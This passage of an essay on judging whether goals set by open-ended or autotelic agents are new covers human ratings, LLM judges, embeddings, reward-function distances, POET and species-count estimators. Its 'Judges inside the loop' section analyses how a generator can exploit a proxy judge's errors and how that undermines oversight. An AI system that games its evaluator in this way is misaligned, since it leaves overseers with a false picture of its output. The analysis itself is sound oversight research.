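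The manuscripts do not show that the model is open-ended, either. To test learnability, one would have to check whether mathematicians who had read the first 300 could predict the later ones better than those who had read only 100.

A new proof also does not imply a new goal. If a model proves a conjecture that a mathematician posed decades ago, the proof is new but the goal is old, because the statement to be proved and the standard for accepting a proof already existed. The goal would more plausibly be new if the model had formulated the statement itself and chosen it as worth proving. To judge whether the goals behind the 722 manuscripts were new, one would need to know who chose each problem, what the alternatives were, and whether anyone had posed it before.

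### People rating machine-made goals

The most direct way to find out what people think of a goal is to ask them. Davidson, Todd and colleagues did this with computer-generated goals in *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (2024; journal version 2025). They first asked participants to explore a simulated child's bedroom and invent a single-player game with a scoring rule. This produced 98 usable games, many of which involved throwing balls or stacking blocks. The researchers translated each game into a small program that calculates a score from a record of someone playing.

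They then built a generator that used MAP-Elites to look for a good game in each of 2,000 categories, defined by how much a game involved throwing, stacking and so on. The 98 human games occupied only 47 of the categories. A generated game counted as matched if it shared a category with a human game, and unmatched otherwise.

A hundred new participants each rated three human games, three matched games and three unmatched games, without knowing where the games came from. They answered seven questions about each game on a five-point scale, and 892 sets of ratings remained after some exclusions. Human and matched games did not differ significantly on any question. Raters found unmatched games harder to understand, less fun to play and less human-like than human games. Creativity ratings did not differ significantly among the three groups.

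This does not prove that the human and matched games were equally creative. The estimated difference was 0.23 in favour of the human games, with a standard error of 0.31, on the scale of the researchers' statistical model rather than the five-point scale. A rough 95% range runs from −0.38 to 0.84, so a moderate advantage for the human games is still possible.

None of the seven questions asked whether a game was new; the closest asked how creatively it was designed. Raters also couldn't see the full collection while evaluating each game, so they had to compare it mostly with games they already knew. Davidson and colleagues report "fairly low" agreement between raters, so they base their conclusions on statistical models of the whole set. One person's rating of one goal is weak evidence, though hundreds of ratings can show that one group of goals is more fun than another.

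### Expert communities

An expert community has a larger memory than any one person because its members can search a shared literature, so it should be a better judge of whether an idea is new in history. In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026) tested experts and language models on research questions, which resemble goals because they specify what to find out before anyone has chosen a method.

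The researchers took 746 recent computer-science papers and used language models to reconstruct the questions the papers addressed. They then gave several models the earlier work behind each paper and asked for five new research questions. In 50 cases, two experts judged whether the paper's question or the best of GPT-5.5's five was less obvious, without knowing which was which. One expert preferred the paper's question in 39 cases and the other in 28. Using the same criteria, the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred the paper's question in only 4 cases and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 9.

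The experts reached the same verdict in 60% of cases. But two judges who both usually prefer the authors' question will often agree even if their opinions on individual cases are unrelated. The first expert preferred GPT-5.5's question in 14% of cases and the authors' in 78%, and called 8% ties. The second expert's figures were 38%, 56% and 6%. If their verdicts were otherwise unrelated, they would agree in (0.14 × 0.38) + (0.78 × 0.56) + (0.08 × 0.06) = 49% of cases. The same calculation for the other pairs gives the right-hand column.

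| Pair of judges | Observed agreement | Expected if unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| the two experts | 60% | 49% |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 52% | 47% |
| first expert and Gemini | 22% | 19% |
| first expert and DeepSeek | 28% | 24% |
| second expert and Gemini | 40% | 36% |
| second expert and DeepSeek | 34% | 32% |

With only 50 cases, even the experts' 11 extra percentage points could be luck. The study is good evidence that these experts and language models lean in opposite directions, but weak evidence that any of them can reliably tell which of two questions is more novel.

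The experts' preference could also have other explanations. The researchers had selected highly cited papers, so the authors' questions had already proved successful, while the generated ones had not. An expert may also recognise the question behind a well-known paper without being told its source. Zhao and colleagues cite a study with more than 100 researchers in which language models' ideas received higher novelty ratings than people's.

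For many of the goals an autotelic agent might set, there is no expert community to judge whether they are new. Experts can search the literature on language models, but there is probably no literature on how to drop a block more loudly.

### Embedding models

An embedding model, which turns images or texts into lists of numbers that a program can compare, can take the place of a human observer. *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models* uses one in ASAL, its method of searching for simulated worlds. Most of the experiments use CLIP, a network that learned from images and accompanying text on the internet. ASAL measures how similar each image from a simulation is to the most similar earlier image, then averages the results. A simulation that never changes scores 1, and a lower average means greater open-endedness.

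The researchers scored all 262,144 members of a family of cellular automata, which are grids whose cells live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive. The best-known member, Conway's Game of Life, scored in the top 5%. This is encouraging, but that group contains about 13,000 automata. The case for the highest-scoring ones rests mainly on the researchers' own observation that the patterns these automata produce neither settle down nor explode.

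In a related search for simulations that look different from one another, the researchers also tried replacing CLIP with DINOv2, a network trained only on images, and with a comparison of raw pixels. Judged by eye, CLIP's results seemed slightly better than DINOv2's, and both seemed much better than the raw-pixel results. The researchers conclude that the choice of foundation model matters little, though they compared only two models, and only informally.

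ASAL measures how much the embedding model's representations of the images differ, so differences that the images do not show do not affect the score. The follow-up *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) focuses on another use of ASAL, in which a person describes a target in words and the search looks for simulations that match. The person's choice of words also determines what the search finds.

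Novelty scores based on embeddings can also favour questions that experts like less. The experts in the study by Sinhahajari and colleagues complained that many generated questions were narrow and tied to the background papers. Yet the authors' questions had embeddings closer to those of the papers, contrary to what the researchers expected from these complaints. Where there was one background paper, one embedding model gave an average similarity of 0.61 for the authors' questions and 0.59 for GPT-5.5's, and another gave 0.54 and 0.46. A novelty score based on distance from earlier work would therefore have favoured the generated questions, many of which the experts found narrow.

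### Language models as judges of interestingness

*OMNI* (2023) uses a language model to judge which tasks are interesting, and has an agent practise tasks that are both interesting and learnable. It assumes that a model trained on vast amounts of human writing has absorbed human notions of what is worth doing. *OMNI-EPIC* (2024) also uses language models to write new tasks and the code for their environments. The program retrieves a fixed number of the most similar tasks from its archive, and a model judges whether the new task is interesting relative to them. The paper compares this step to checking the literature before publishing an idea.

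The judge in OMNI-EPIC gives one verdict on whether a task is interesting, and "interesting" can mean novel, surprising, diverse or worthwhile. A useful task that is only slightly new and a very unusual task that is useless might both pass. The verdict also depends on which tasks the program retrieves from the archive. If the archive already contains the same task under a very different description, and the program fails to retrieve it, the judge may call the task new.

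How a person asks for a verdict can also change it. Sinhahajari and colleagues had Gemini and DeepSeek score research questions from 0 to 3. When the models scored each question separately, both rated the best of GPT-5.5's five questions above the authors' question for non-obviousness in 27% of cases. When they scored the questions side by side, the figure rose to 49%.

Each of these comparisons set five questions by GPT-5.5 against one by the authors. If all six were equally good and no scores tied, one of GPT-5.5's would come first in 5/6, or 83%, of cases. A high win rate for GPT-5.5 is therefore not enough to prove that the judges were biased. The experts' preference for the authors' questions is stronger evidence against the judges.

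Gemini's ratings were closer to the experts' view when it was asked a more specific question: how closely each question stuck to one source, on a scale from 0 (broadest) to 3 (narrowest). GPT-5.5's questions averaged 1.35, even when only the best of its five scores was counted each time, compared with 0.47 for the authors' questions. Gemini could identify the narrowness that the experts had noticed, but its general ratings of novelty had not reflected it.

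*GENIE* (2026) uses this approach more systematically by splitting novelty into features. For stories, these are plot, setting, style, perspective, social atmosphere and agent (the characters). A language model writes questions about each feature, and the method compares the answers for one story with those for a population of other stories. The story's novelty on a feature is the average dissimilarity of the answers.

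Suppose the only question about setting is where the story takes place, and the answer is a lighthouse. If eight of the ten stories in the population also take place in a lighthouse and the other two somewhere completely different, the score is 0.2. If only one of the ten does, the score is 0.9. GENIE therefore measures how rare a feature is in a population that the user chooses. In the main experiment, the population was 3,404 stories by 21 language models.

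The researchers asked human annotators to judge how similar the two answers were in each of 3,000 pairs. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the annotators' agreement was 0.59 with each other and 0.66 with the language model. The model therefore did about as well as another person, although comparing two short answers is much easier than judging a whole story. GENIE's output also changed when the researchers altered one feature of a story, but not when they only paraphrased it.

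Incoherent stories can score falsely high because their answers are unlike those of other stories. The researchers therefore remove them with a separate model that scores coherence. They chose the cut-off score after inspecting examples, so a human judgement of quality still affects which stories can score as novel under GENIE.

### An agent's own history and the human record

Zhao and colleagues applied Boden's distinction between ideas new to their creator and ideas new in history. They studied six language models on a research task by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in which an agent repeatedly modifies a program that trains a language model. The agent keeps a change if it lowers the trained model's prediction error. Each agent made 100 attempts.

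The researchers compared each idea with the agent's own history in two ways. On the finer criterion, an idea is new if the agent has never set the same variables to the same values. On the coarser one, it is new only if the agent has never changed the same variable or combination of variables. An agent that sets the learning rate to 0.01, then 0.02, then 0.03 has three new ideas on the finer criterion but one on the coarser. The table also shows the share of changes each agent kept and a measure of novelty relative to human knowledge.

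| Model | Changes kept | New values | New variables | No outside source credited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 24% | 91% | 40% | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 23% | 84% | 31% | 94% |
| GLM-5.2 | 23% | 90% | 39% | 85% |
| GPT-5.5 | 28% | 96% | 22% | – |
| Kimi K3 | 22% | 96% | 48% | 90% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 24% | 96% | 42% | 90% |

GPT-5.5 tied for first place on the finer criterion but came last on the coarser one. In 64 of its attempts, it changed the same variables as in the previous attempt. DeepSeek also scored low on the coarser criterion, in its case because 60 of its attempts returned to variables it had tried earlier and left.

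The last column is a poor measure of whether an idea is new in history. A language model read each agent's reasoning and counted an idea as known only if the reasoning explicitly based it on a specific outside source and the change stayed within what that source supported. An agent that reused a well-known trick without crediting anyone would receive full marks. The scores of 85% to 94% therefore reflect how rarely the agents credited sources, and finding out how many ideas were new would require a literature search. The researchers could not calculate this score for Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 because the raw reasoning was unavailable.

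Agents that tried more new variables tended to improve the program more. The correlation was 0.79, but with only six agents it was not statistically significant (p = 0.063). Ideas that counted as new under the coarser criterion made up 37% of attempts but produced 63% of the total improvement. Part of the reason may be that the first change to a variable has more room to help than the fifth, however creative the agent is. Zhao and colleagues did not test whether making an agent explore more would improve its results.

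The ideas in this experiment were also means to a goal that the task had fixed in advance. Every agent had the same overall goal of lowering the prediction error, and an agent could score 100% on every measure of novelty here without changing it.

### Judges inside the loop

In OMNI and OMNI-EPIC, the judge's verdicts influence what the system does next. Hughes and colleagues call such a judge a proxy observer, because it stands in for the outside observer the system is meant to satisfy. They describe AlphaGo as observing itself, since it plays against its own policy and learns from discoveries that challenge it. By their definition, a system could be open-ended to itself, like a person whose insights each lead to the next.

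A proxy observer can judge far more artifacts than people could, but it also influences which artifacts it will have to judge later. Suppose a language model judges 1,000 goals, of which only 20 are really new. It approves all 20, but also approves 49 (5%) of the other 980 because they add an odd condition to a familiar goal, such as stacking three blocks while the lamp is blinking. The model is wrong in only 49 of its 1,000 verdicts, but those mistakes make up 71% of the 69 goals it approved.

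Suppose the generator makes the next 1,000 goals by varying the approved ones, and the variants keep their odd conditions. About 710 of the new goals will have the same flaw, and the judge will approve them all. Its error rate will rise from 5% to at least 71%, although the judge hasn't changed. The generator now exploits the judge's weakness, though nobody intended it to. An accuracy test on the first batch would therefore underestimate the judge's error rate on the second, so people need to keep checking samples of the system's current output.

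The game generator of Davidson and colleagues had a judge of this kind, a formula that scores a game on 89 features. The researchers chose the weights to distinguish the 98 human games from about 100,000 corrupted copies. While developing the formula, they looked for corrupted games with high scores and added features to correct these mistakes. Half of the 2,000 generated games scored above the median human game. But raters found unmatched games less human-like than human ones, even after the analysis accounted for the formula's score.

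Games with higher scores also tended to be rated less creative. Davidson and colleagues suspect that the formula gives its highest scores to the most typical games, which are not particularly creative. A search for new goals that used only this formula would tend to favour typical goals within each category.

The experts in the study by Sinhahajari and colleagues noticed a related weakness in the generated questions, many of which imitated the form of a research gap without being very original. A system that rewarded questions for high scores from the language-model judges might produce more of this imitation. For a similar reason, the ASAL researchers left neural cellular automata, in which a neural network sets the rules, out of their search for open-ended simulations. They suspected that such a flexible system could score well without producing any meaningful structure.

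AlphaGo is harder to mislead in this way, because the rules of Go determine who wins. But self-play can still miss weaknesses. Researchers later found strategies that beat reimplementations of AlphaZero and were simple enough for amateurs to learn. A proof checker is similarly limited, since it can reject an invalid proof but cannot determine whether the theorem was worth proving.

Oversight becomes harder when people can no longer learn from a system's output. By the 2024 definition, the system is then no longer open-ended for them, and Hughes and colleagues add that people can no longer guide it in an informed way. Automatic checks cover only what someone has specified, and language-model judges may favour the opposite of what experts prefer. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* that later, more novel artifacts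 may pose risks that artifacts judged safe earlier did not. Overseers would therefore have to repeat their checks as the system changes, and treat it as a warning if experts who study its output stop getting better at predicting what comes next.

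## Deciding whether a goal is new

To judge whether a goal is new, an observer needs some idea of when two goals are the same. Sigaud and colleagues leave this to the observer. They define a learning problem as open-ended if its goals come from a process that never stops producing goals the observer considers new.

Counting to ever larger numbers and aiming for ever higher speeds are trivial cases that satisfy this definition for a naive observer. An observer with a tolerance, who ignores small differences, can run out of new speeds but not new numbers. Suppose a robot cannot exceed 2 metres per second and aims for 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, halving the remaining gap each time. An observer who lists a target only if it is at least 0.25 away from everything already listed will add 1, 1.5 and 1.75, then nothing more. An observer of the counting robot who requires a gap of 10 will still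 add 1, 11, 21 and so on forever.

Sigaud and colleagues suggest two ways to exclude trivial cases. One is to use a stricter observer, who accepts only goals that are "substantially new" or "interestingly new". The other is to require second-order novelty, where one open-ended process generates goal spaces and another generates goals within each space. Ever taller stacks are first-order novelty if the robot's goal space contained every height from the start. A robot that moves from goals about where blocks are to goals about how they sound has acquired a new goal space. But they concede that a series of goal spaces can be trivial too. A robot might set goals about the position of one block, then of two blocks together, then three, and each space would be formally new.

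### Wording and success states

The simplest criterion is that two goals are the same if their wording is the same. A program can apply it using only the two sentences. The program will treat "put the red block on the blue one" and "put the blue block under the red one" as different goals. It will also treat "leave the blocks as another robot left them yesterday" as the same goal every day.

Comparing embeddings instead of exact words does not fully solve this problem. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (Deng, Brucks and Toubia, 2026) examined ideas for fitness products. Two people both suggested eating more fruit, but the embeddings of their suggestions had a similarity of only 0.37. A language model's ideas for a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope had a similarity of 0.71, largely because both descriptions mentioned sensors, tracking and an app.

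The researchers therefore sorted each idea by its industry context, the psychological need it served and the form of the product. These had 9, 9 and 10 categories respectively, giving 810 possible combinations. Ninety-nine people with ten ideas each covered 208 combinations, while 99 separate GPT-4o sessions covered 89. The people's ideas were also more diverse on embedding-based measures, but on one such measure the standardised gap was two to three times as large. Sorting by category reduces the influence of wording, but it can distinguish at most 810 ideas.

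Each goal comes with a test of success, so one can also compare the tests. On this criterion, two goals are the same if their tests accept exactly the same states of the world. An observer needs a description of the possible states and a way to run both tests on all of them. If each of five blocks can be in any of ten places, a program can check all 100,000 arrangements, but if the states are camera images, it can check only a sample.

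Some agents use a version of this criterion to form goals. *Intrinsic motivations and open-ended learning* (2019) describes agents that turn a change in the world into a goal only if the change is new to them, so that they do not form a goal they already have.

The criterion gives odd results when a test refers to the past. Suppose the robot's goal is to drop a block more loudly than before, and its loudest drop so far measured 60 decibels. Any drop above 60 meets the goal, but after a drop of 65 decibels, only drops above 65 do. If a state describes only the present, the robot gets a new goal every time it breaks its record. If the state also includes the record, the test never changes and the robot keeps the same goal.

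### Rewards that rank behaviour alike

Many agents learn from a reward function, which assigns a number to each step. A reward function ranks policies by their expected total reward, with each step's reward multiplied by a discount factor γ for every step of delay. One can therefore say that two reward functions express the same goal if they rank all policies in the same order.

The numerical difference between two reward functions is a poor guide to whether they rank policies the same way. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, point out that multiplying every reward by a large constant changes the numbers greatly but not the ranking. Conversely, a tiny reward and a tiny penalty for the same thing are numerically close but rank policies in opposite orders.

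Reward shaping is another reason not to compare the numbers directly. Engineers often add hints to a reward function to speed up learning. In potential shaping, they give each state s a value Φ(s), called its potential, and add the following bonus whenever the agent moves from s to s′:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose γ is 0.9, and the potential is 0 when the red block is on the table, 5 when the gripper holds it above the blue block, and 10 when it rests on the blue block. Lifting the block gives a bonus of 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5. Placing it on the blue block gives 0.9 × 10 − 5 = 4. Each step it stays there gives 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1. With discounting, the bonuses add up to 4.5 + 3.6 − 8.1 = 0. A robot that lifts the block and returns it to the table gains 4.5 and then loses 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so its total is also 0. A robot that never touches the block gets 0 too.

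In general, the discounted bonuses add up to minus the potential of the starting state, whatever the agent does, so although they can help an agent learn, they cannot change which policies are better. If a measure of goal novelty reacted to these bonuses, it would count a new goal whenever an engineer adjusted them.

Skalse and colleagues cite a theorem that two reward functions rank all policies the same way in a given environment if and only if one can be turned into the other by multiplying it by a positive constant, adding potential shaping, and redistributing reward among an action's possible outcomes without changing the action's average reward.

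Two reward functions can also be nearly the same, so researchers have looked for a distance between them. Gleave and co-authors proposed one called EPIC in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020). It first converts each reward function R into a standard form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here a is the action that leads from s to s′, A is a random action, S and S′ are independent random states, and E is the average over them. Potential shaping in R cancels out in this expression. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over many sampled transitions, and the distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites.

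Because EPIC samples states independently, it includes jumps that could never happen, such as a block being on the floor one moment and on top of a stack the next. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that learned reward functions give inaccurate values for these jumps because they are so unlike the training data.

STARC distances take the environment into account. Computing one involves converting each reward function to a standard form that removes shaping and redistribution, dividing that form by its overall size so that scale does not matter, and measuring the distance between the results. Skalse and colleagues prove that a small STARC distance limits how much an agent can lose under one reward function by optimising the other. A large distance guarantees that the worst-case loss is substantial. Skalse and colleagues also show that EPIC provides neither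 guarantee under their measure of loss.

A drawback is that two reward functions may express the same goal in one environment and different goals in another. Suppose a falling block is equally likely to land on the left or the right. One function gives a reward of 1 wherever it lands, while the other gives 2 on the left and 0 on the right. Both give 1 on average, so they rank policies alike. If someone tilts the table so that the block lands on the left 70% of the time, the second function gives 1.4 on average, while the first still gives 1. Dropping the block is then better than an action with a reward of 1.2 under the second function, but worse under the first.

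*Skill-Based Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Reward Matching* (2022) uses one such distance, EPIC, to find which of an agent's self-taught skills best fits the reward function of a new task. An autotelic agent could compare a new goal with its old ones in the same way, if each goal has a reward function.

### Patterns of success across agents

Under a fourth criterion, a goal's novelty depends on which agents do well at it, not on its content. In *Enhanced POET*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020) developed this criterion for obstacle courses. The original POET compared courses by features its designers picked, such as stump height and gap width, so it could detect only the kinds of difference they had thought of.

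Enhanced POET characterizes a course by the scores that all current and archived two-legged walking agents get on it. The program clips very low and very high scores, because complete failure and easy success are of little use for learning. It then replaces the scores with ranks scaled to between −0.5 and 0.5. The distance between two courses is the straight-line distance between their lists of ranks, and the program uses these distances to calculate novelty as sparseness.

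For example, an agent that walks with one leg raised wastes energy and comes last on flat ground, but it may come first on a course with high stumps. That change in ranking would make the course new. Making a task harder without changing the ranking does not make it new. If three robots score 90, 70 and 40 on one task and 50, 35 and 10 on a harder one, their ranks are 0.5, 0 and −0.5 on both, so the distance between the tasks is 0. If a third task reverses the order, its distance from each of the others is √(1² + 0² + 1²) = 1.41.

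Wang and colleagues tested the measure on the original obstacle courses. It led to courses as diverse and difficult as those from the hand-picked features, but required about 82% more computation. This is a good result for a measure that contains no information about stumps or gaps. The measure needs a varied set of agents, because a single agent would always rank first and every task would look the same.

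### The six goals scored

We need a few more details before applying these four criteria to the robot's six goals. Suppose the tests for the two stacking goals require at least three and at least four blocks, but the reward for both is the height of the tallest stack. The other goals give a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The robot's description of the world includes sound and its record for loudness. Yesterday's robot left the red block on the blue one, and the test for the last goal checks only for that arrangement.

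Three robots, A, B and C, attempt each goal. The last column ranks the robots from best to worst. Each goal is compared with the ones above it.

| Goal | Wording | Success states | Ranking of policies | Pattern of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. red on blue | new | new | new | new (A, B, C) |
| 2. blue under red | new | same as 1 | same as 1 | same as 1 (A, B, C) |
| 3. stack three | new | new | new | new (B, A, C) |
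| 4. stack four | new | new | same as 3 | new (A, C, B) |
| 5. louder drop | new | new | new | new (C, B, A) |
| 6. as left yesterday | new | same as 1 | same as 1 | same as 5 (C, B, A) |
| distinct goals | 6 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Goals 1 and 2 differ only in wording. Any test that accepts red on blue also accepts blue under red, so the two goals reward the same behaviour and suit the same robots.

The stack of four is a new goal by some criteria but not by others. A stack of three meets goal 3 but not goal 4, so the success states differ. The rewards are identical because a taller stack is always better under both goals. If the engineer had rewarded only success, the rewards would differ too, because a robot that always stopped at three would earn something for goal 3 and nothing for goal 4. The pattern of success has also changed, because placing a fourth block requires a longer reach, and B,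 the best at stacking three, has too short an arm.

The louder drop meets every criterion, but it meets the last three only because the robot has a microphone. Without one, the robot's test would have nothing to check, and no policy could earn a reward for loudness.

Yesterday's arrangement happens to be red on blue, so goal 6 counts as a repeat of goal 1 under two criteria. Under the pattern of success, goal 6 matches the loud drop, an unrelated goal. C does best at goal 6 because it was at the table yesterday and the others have to guess, and C is also the loudest. Such coincidences are likely with only three robots, which can finish in six different orders if there are no ties, compared with 120 for five robots. Any fixed set of robots can therefore distinguish only finitely many goals, but Enhanced POET keeps adding agents as it runs.

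A language model used to judge novelty could apply any of these criteria, and whether it classified goal 4 or goal 6 as new would depend on the criterion.

### Counting distinct goals over time

Once an observer has chosen a criterion, they can plot the number of distinct goals against time. Sigaud and colleagues suggest extrapolating this curve and counting the agent as open-ended if the curve grows logarithmically, linearly or faster, but not if it approaches a constant. Bedau and colleagues use a stricter meaning of "unbounded" that would exclude logarithmic growth, so the two approaches can give opposite results for the same curve.

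A finite run may not show whether the number of distinct goals is bounded. The table compares two formulas for that number after n attempts, one that grows without limit and one that never reaches 80.

| Goals set (n) | 20 · ln(1 + n/10) | 80n/(n + 62) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 36 | 36 |
| 100 | 48 | 49 |
| 200 | 61 | 61 |
| 1,000 | 92 | 75 |
| 10,000 | 138 | 80 |

After 200 goals, the two curves differ by less than one goal. A run of 1,000 goals would separate them, but one could construct another pair that agrees up to 1,000. More data can rule out particular formulas, but a process that has kept going so far may still stop at any time.

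Wang and colleagues measured the progress of Enhanced POET by the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved, or ANNECS. A new environment counts if it is neither too easy nor too hard for all the agents produced so far and some agent eventually solves it. The original POET and the enhanced version had similar scores early on, but the original's levelled off after about 20,000 iterations. The enhanced version was still producing new environments at 60,000, in runs that took about 12 days on 750 processor cores.

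The enhanced version slowed slightly after 30,000 iterations. Wang and colleagues attribute this to harder environments, which take longer to solve, rather than to the system "petering out". They still expect the curve to flatten eventually, because such a simple world has only so many obstacles that an agent can physically cross.

*Augmentative Topology Agents For Open-Ended Learning* (2022) interprets a rising ANNECS curve as a sign that the algorithm keeps producing "novel and interesting environments". The score supports only the narrower conclusion that the algorithm keeps creating problems it can't yet solve and then solving them. Stacks of four, five and six blocks could each add a point, even if the same robots did best every time. Two near-copies of a hard course could also both count if the algorithm created them before it had solved either.

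Emilio Cartoni and Gianluca Baldassarre proposed a different approach in 2018, a test with two phases. In a long intrinsic phase, the agent explores an environment without external rewards or tasks. In the extrinsic phase, it faces previously unknown tasks from the same environment. *REAL-X* (2020) describes a robot competition with this format. Each of its 50 test tasks requires the robot to arrange objects in a given way. The robot can still learn during the test, but this helps little because time is limited.

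The test allows a fair comparison between agents that set themselves different goals. But it measures how well an agent prepared for the tester's tasks, not whether the agent's own goals were new. A robot that spent the intrinsic phase inventing ways to make noise would do badly in a test about arranging objects. Sigaud and colleagues likewise call the method practical but say it does not truly evaluate open-endedness.

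### Estimating how many goals remain

An observer can also ask how many kinds of goal the robot has yet to set. Ecologists face the same question when they have caught some species and want to know how many they missed. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) describes how Bradley Efron and Ronald Thisted asked this about Shakespeare's vocabulary, treating his works as a sample of the words he knew.

Suppose the robot has set 200 goals, and the observer sorts them into 60 types. It set 30 of these types once, 15 twice and the remaining 15 more often. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next goal will be of a new type is the number of types seen once divided by the number of goals:

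30/200 = 15%

If the robot chooses a given type of goal with probability p each time, the chance that this type is missing from the first n goals and then comes next is p(1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that it occurs exactly once in n + 1 goals is (n + 1)p(1 − p)ⁿ, because it could be in any of n + 1 places. Adding up each of these chances over all types shows that the chance that the goal after the first n is new exactly equals the expected number of types seen once in n + 1 goals, divided by n + 1. Using 200 goals instead of 201 makes little difference.

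A formula by the statistician Anne Chao estimates the total number of types from those seen once and twice:

60 + 30²/(2 × 15) = 90

So the formula estimates that at least about 30 types remain unseen. Another method divides the 60 observed types by 0.85, the share of future goals that should belong to them, which gives about 71 types in total. This method assumes that all types are equally popular, but the data suggest that they are not. If the robot chose equally often among 90 types, we would expect it to have shown about 80 of them after 200 goals. It showed only 60, so the missing types must be unusually rare.

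These calculations assume that the robot chooses each goal independently, with probabilities that never change. Real agents often break this assumption by practising the same goal repeatedly. Suppose a robot attempts each goal three times in a row and then moves on to one it has never tried. Whenever it finishes a set of three, no goal has occurred exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next goal is new is zero, even though it is certain to be new.

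### Estimates for language models

Independence is more plausible when someone asks a language model the same question in many separate sessions. In *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) used this approach to estimate how many theorems nine models could name. They asked each model 30,000 times for 20 theorems and treated two names as the same theorem if they led to the same page in a reference source. ChatGPT-3.5 named 868 theorems and ChatGPT-4o named 702. But ChatGPT-4o's list had a larger share of rare items, so its estimated total was higher (1,189 compared with 1,064).

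They also asked each model 1,000 times to invent a job it would like if it could dream, which is closer to setting a goal. Here they treated two answers as the same if their embeddings were close enough. A small LLaMA model gave 770 different jobs, with an estimated total of 3,386. DeepSeek-V3 gave only 7, with an estimated total of 10. These models are now old, but the method does not depend on which model is tested.

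Li and colleagues checked the theorem and disease estimates by hiding part of the data, and their predictions matched the hidden part well when it was up to three times as large as the rest. But the published totals extrapolate to 100 times as many answers, and that far out the result can depend heavily on how many of the frequency counts the formula uses. If 1,000 answers were all different, the formula would predict about 5,800 further types using the first six counts and about 9,500 using the first ten. Li and colleagues chose how many counts to use by cross-validation and found that the choice made little difference for their data, but a stream of goals that rarely repeats would be a harder case. *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) notes that estimates of this kind are sensitive to how one smooths the counts.

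Other researchers use the same statistics to correct for small samples. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) groups a model's answers by meaning and finds that counting the groups underestimates the number of possible meanings. Under one simple model of how common the meanings are, ten answers are expected to miss at least one meaning if there are more than four. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) reduces each model's sample of claims to the same estimated coverage before comparing their diversity. The same correction would help in comparing two robots, because the one with the longer record would otherwise seem more inventive.

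*Forking* (2026) applies the method to training text to predict how often a familiar passage will continue in a way that the training data did not contain. The estimate followed changes in novelty closely but was too low overall. Neither text nor most agents' goals come from independent draws.

*NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) analyses systems that generate candidates, check them, keep the good ones and retrain on them. It shows that the Good–Turing estimate for such a system applies to the current batch, not to everything the system has ever found. Suppose a robot sets 100 different goals today, all of which are already in last year's archive. Each occurs once in today's batch, so the estimated chance of a new goal is 100%, even though none of today's goals was new.

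Retraining also changes the probabilities. Suppose the probability of a goal the robot has kept, relative to one it has never tried, grows by a factor of 1.65 each round. After 20 rounds, this ratio has grown by a factor of about 22,000. Avestimehr and colleagues prove that under this kind of feedback the untried goal may never appear, even though the robot could have chosen it at the start. Pulling the probabilities back towards a fixed starting distribution in each round prevents this.

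### Goals outside the old goal space

The estimate of 90 types assumes that all 90 were already in the robot's goal space. Suppose two robots have identical records, with 200 goals of 60 types and the same 30 types seen once. One robot's goal space will never change, while the other robot will get a microphone tomorrow and start setting goals about sound. Both robots get the same estimates, 15% and 90 types, because the estimates depend only on the records.

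The counts do not show the change afterwards either. The first goal about sound counts as one more type that the robot had not set before, just as a rare arrangement of blocks would, and about 15% of goals should be of new types anyway.

With fixed probabilities, the expected share of new types can only fall, because p(1 − p)ⁿ gets smaller as n grows. A lasting rise in a long record would therefore be evidence that the probabilities had changed. But it would not prove second-order novelty, since the robot may have started setting goals that it could have set all along.

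Continued growth in the number of distinct discoveries does not prove that the space of possible discoveries is expanding, because the number can grow without levelling off even when the space is fixed. Avestimehr and colleagues consider a fixed space of infinitely many discoveries in which the probability of the j-th most common is proportional to 1/j^α, where α is greater than 1. The number of distinct discoveries then grows as the number of attempts to the power 1/α. If α is 2, a hundred times as many attempts yield ten times as many distinct discoveries.

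To identify second-order novelty, an observer has to check whether the old versions of the robot's representation and goal generator could have produced the new goal. The answer depends on how the engineer set them up. If the representation covers all possible camera images and the generator can pick any of them, every goal that a single image can show is in the goal space from the start.

Avestimehr and colleagues prove that a system whose retraining never adds new possibilities can discover only what it could have generated at the start. Discovering anything else requires another source of possibilities, such as mutation, new combinations or human guidance. They add that neural networks may give almost every output a tiny probability, so the practical limit is what a system can generate with its available computing power. A goal with a probability of one in a trillion belongs to the robot's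 goal space in principle, but a robot that set 200 goals a day would take about 14 million years, on average, to generate it.

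## Attempts to measure novelty without an observer

Some researchers have tried to use physics and the theory of computation to define novelty so that nobody has to judge which goals or behaviours are alike. They work out what a system of a given size or a program of a given length could do, and count anything beyond that as new. These definitions contain no list of features, but each depends on other kinds of choices.

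### Outlasting an isolated system

A system with finitely many states and a fixed deterministic rule must eventually repeat itself. If it has 16 states, it must return to an earlier state within 16 steps, and it then repeats the sequence that followed that state. The longest time such a system can run without repeating is called its Poincaré recurrence time.

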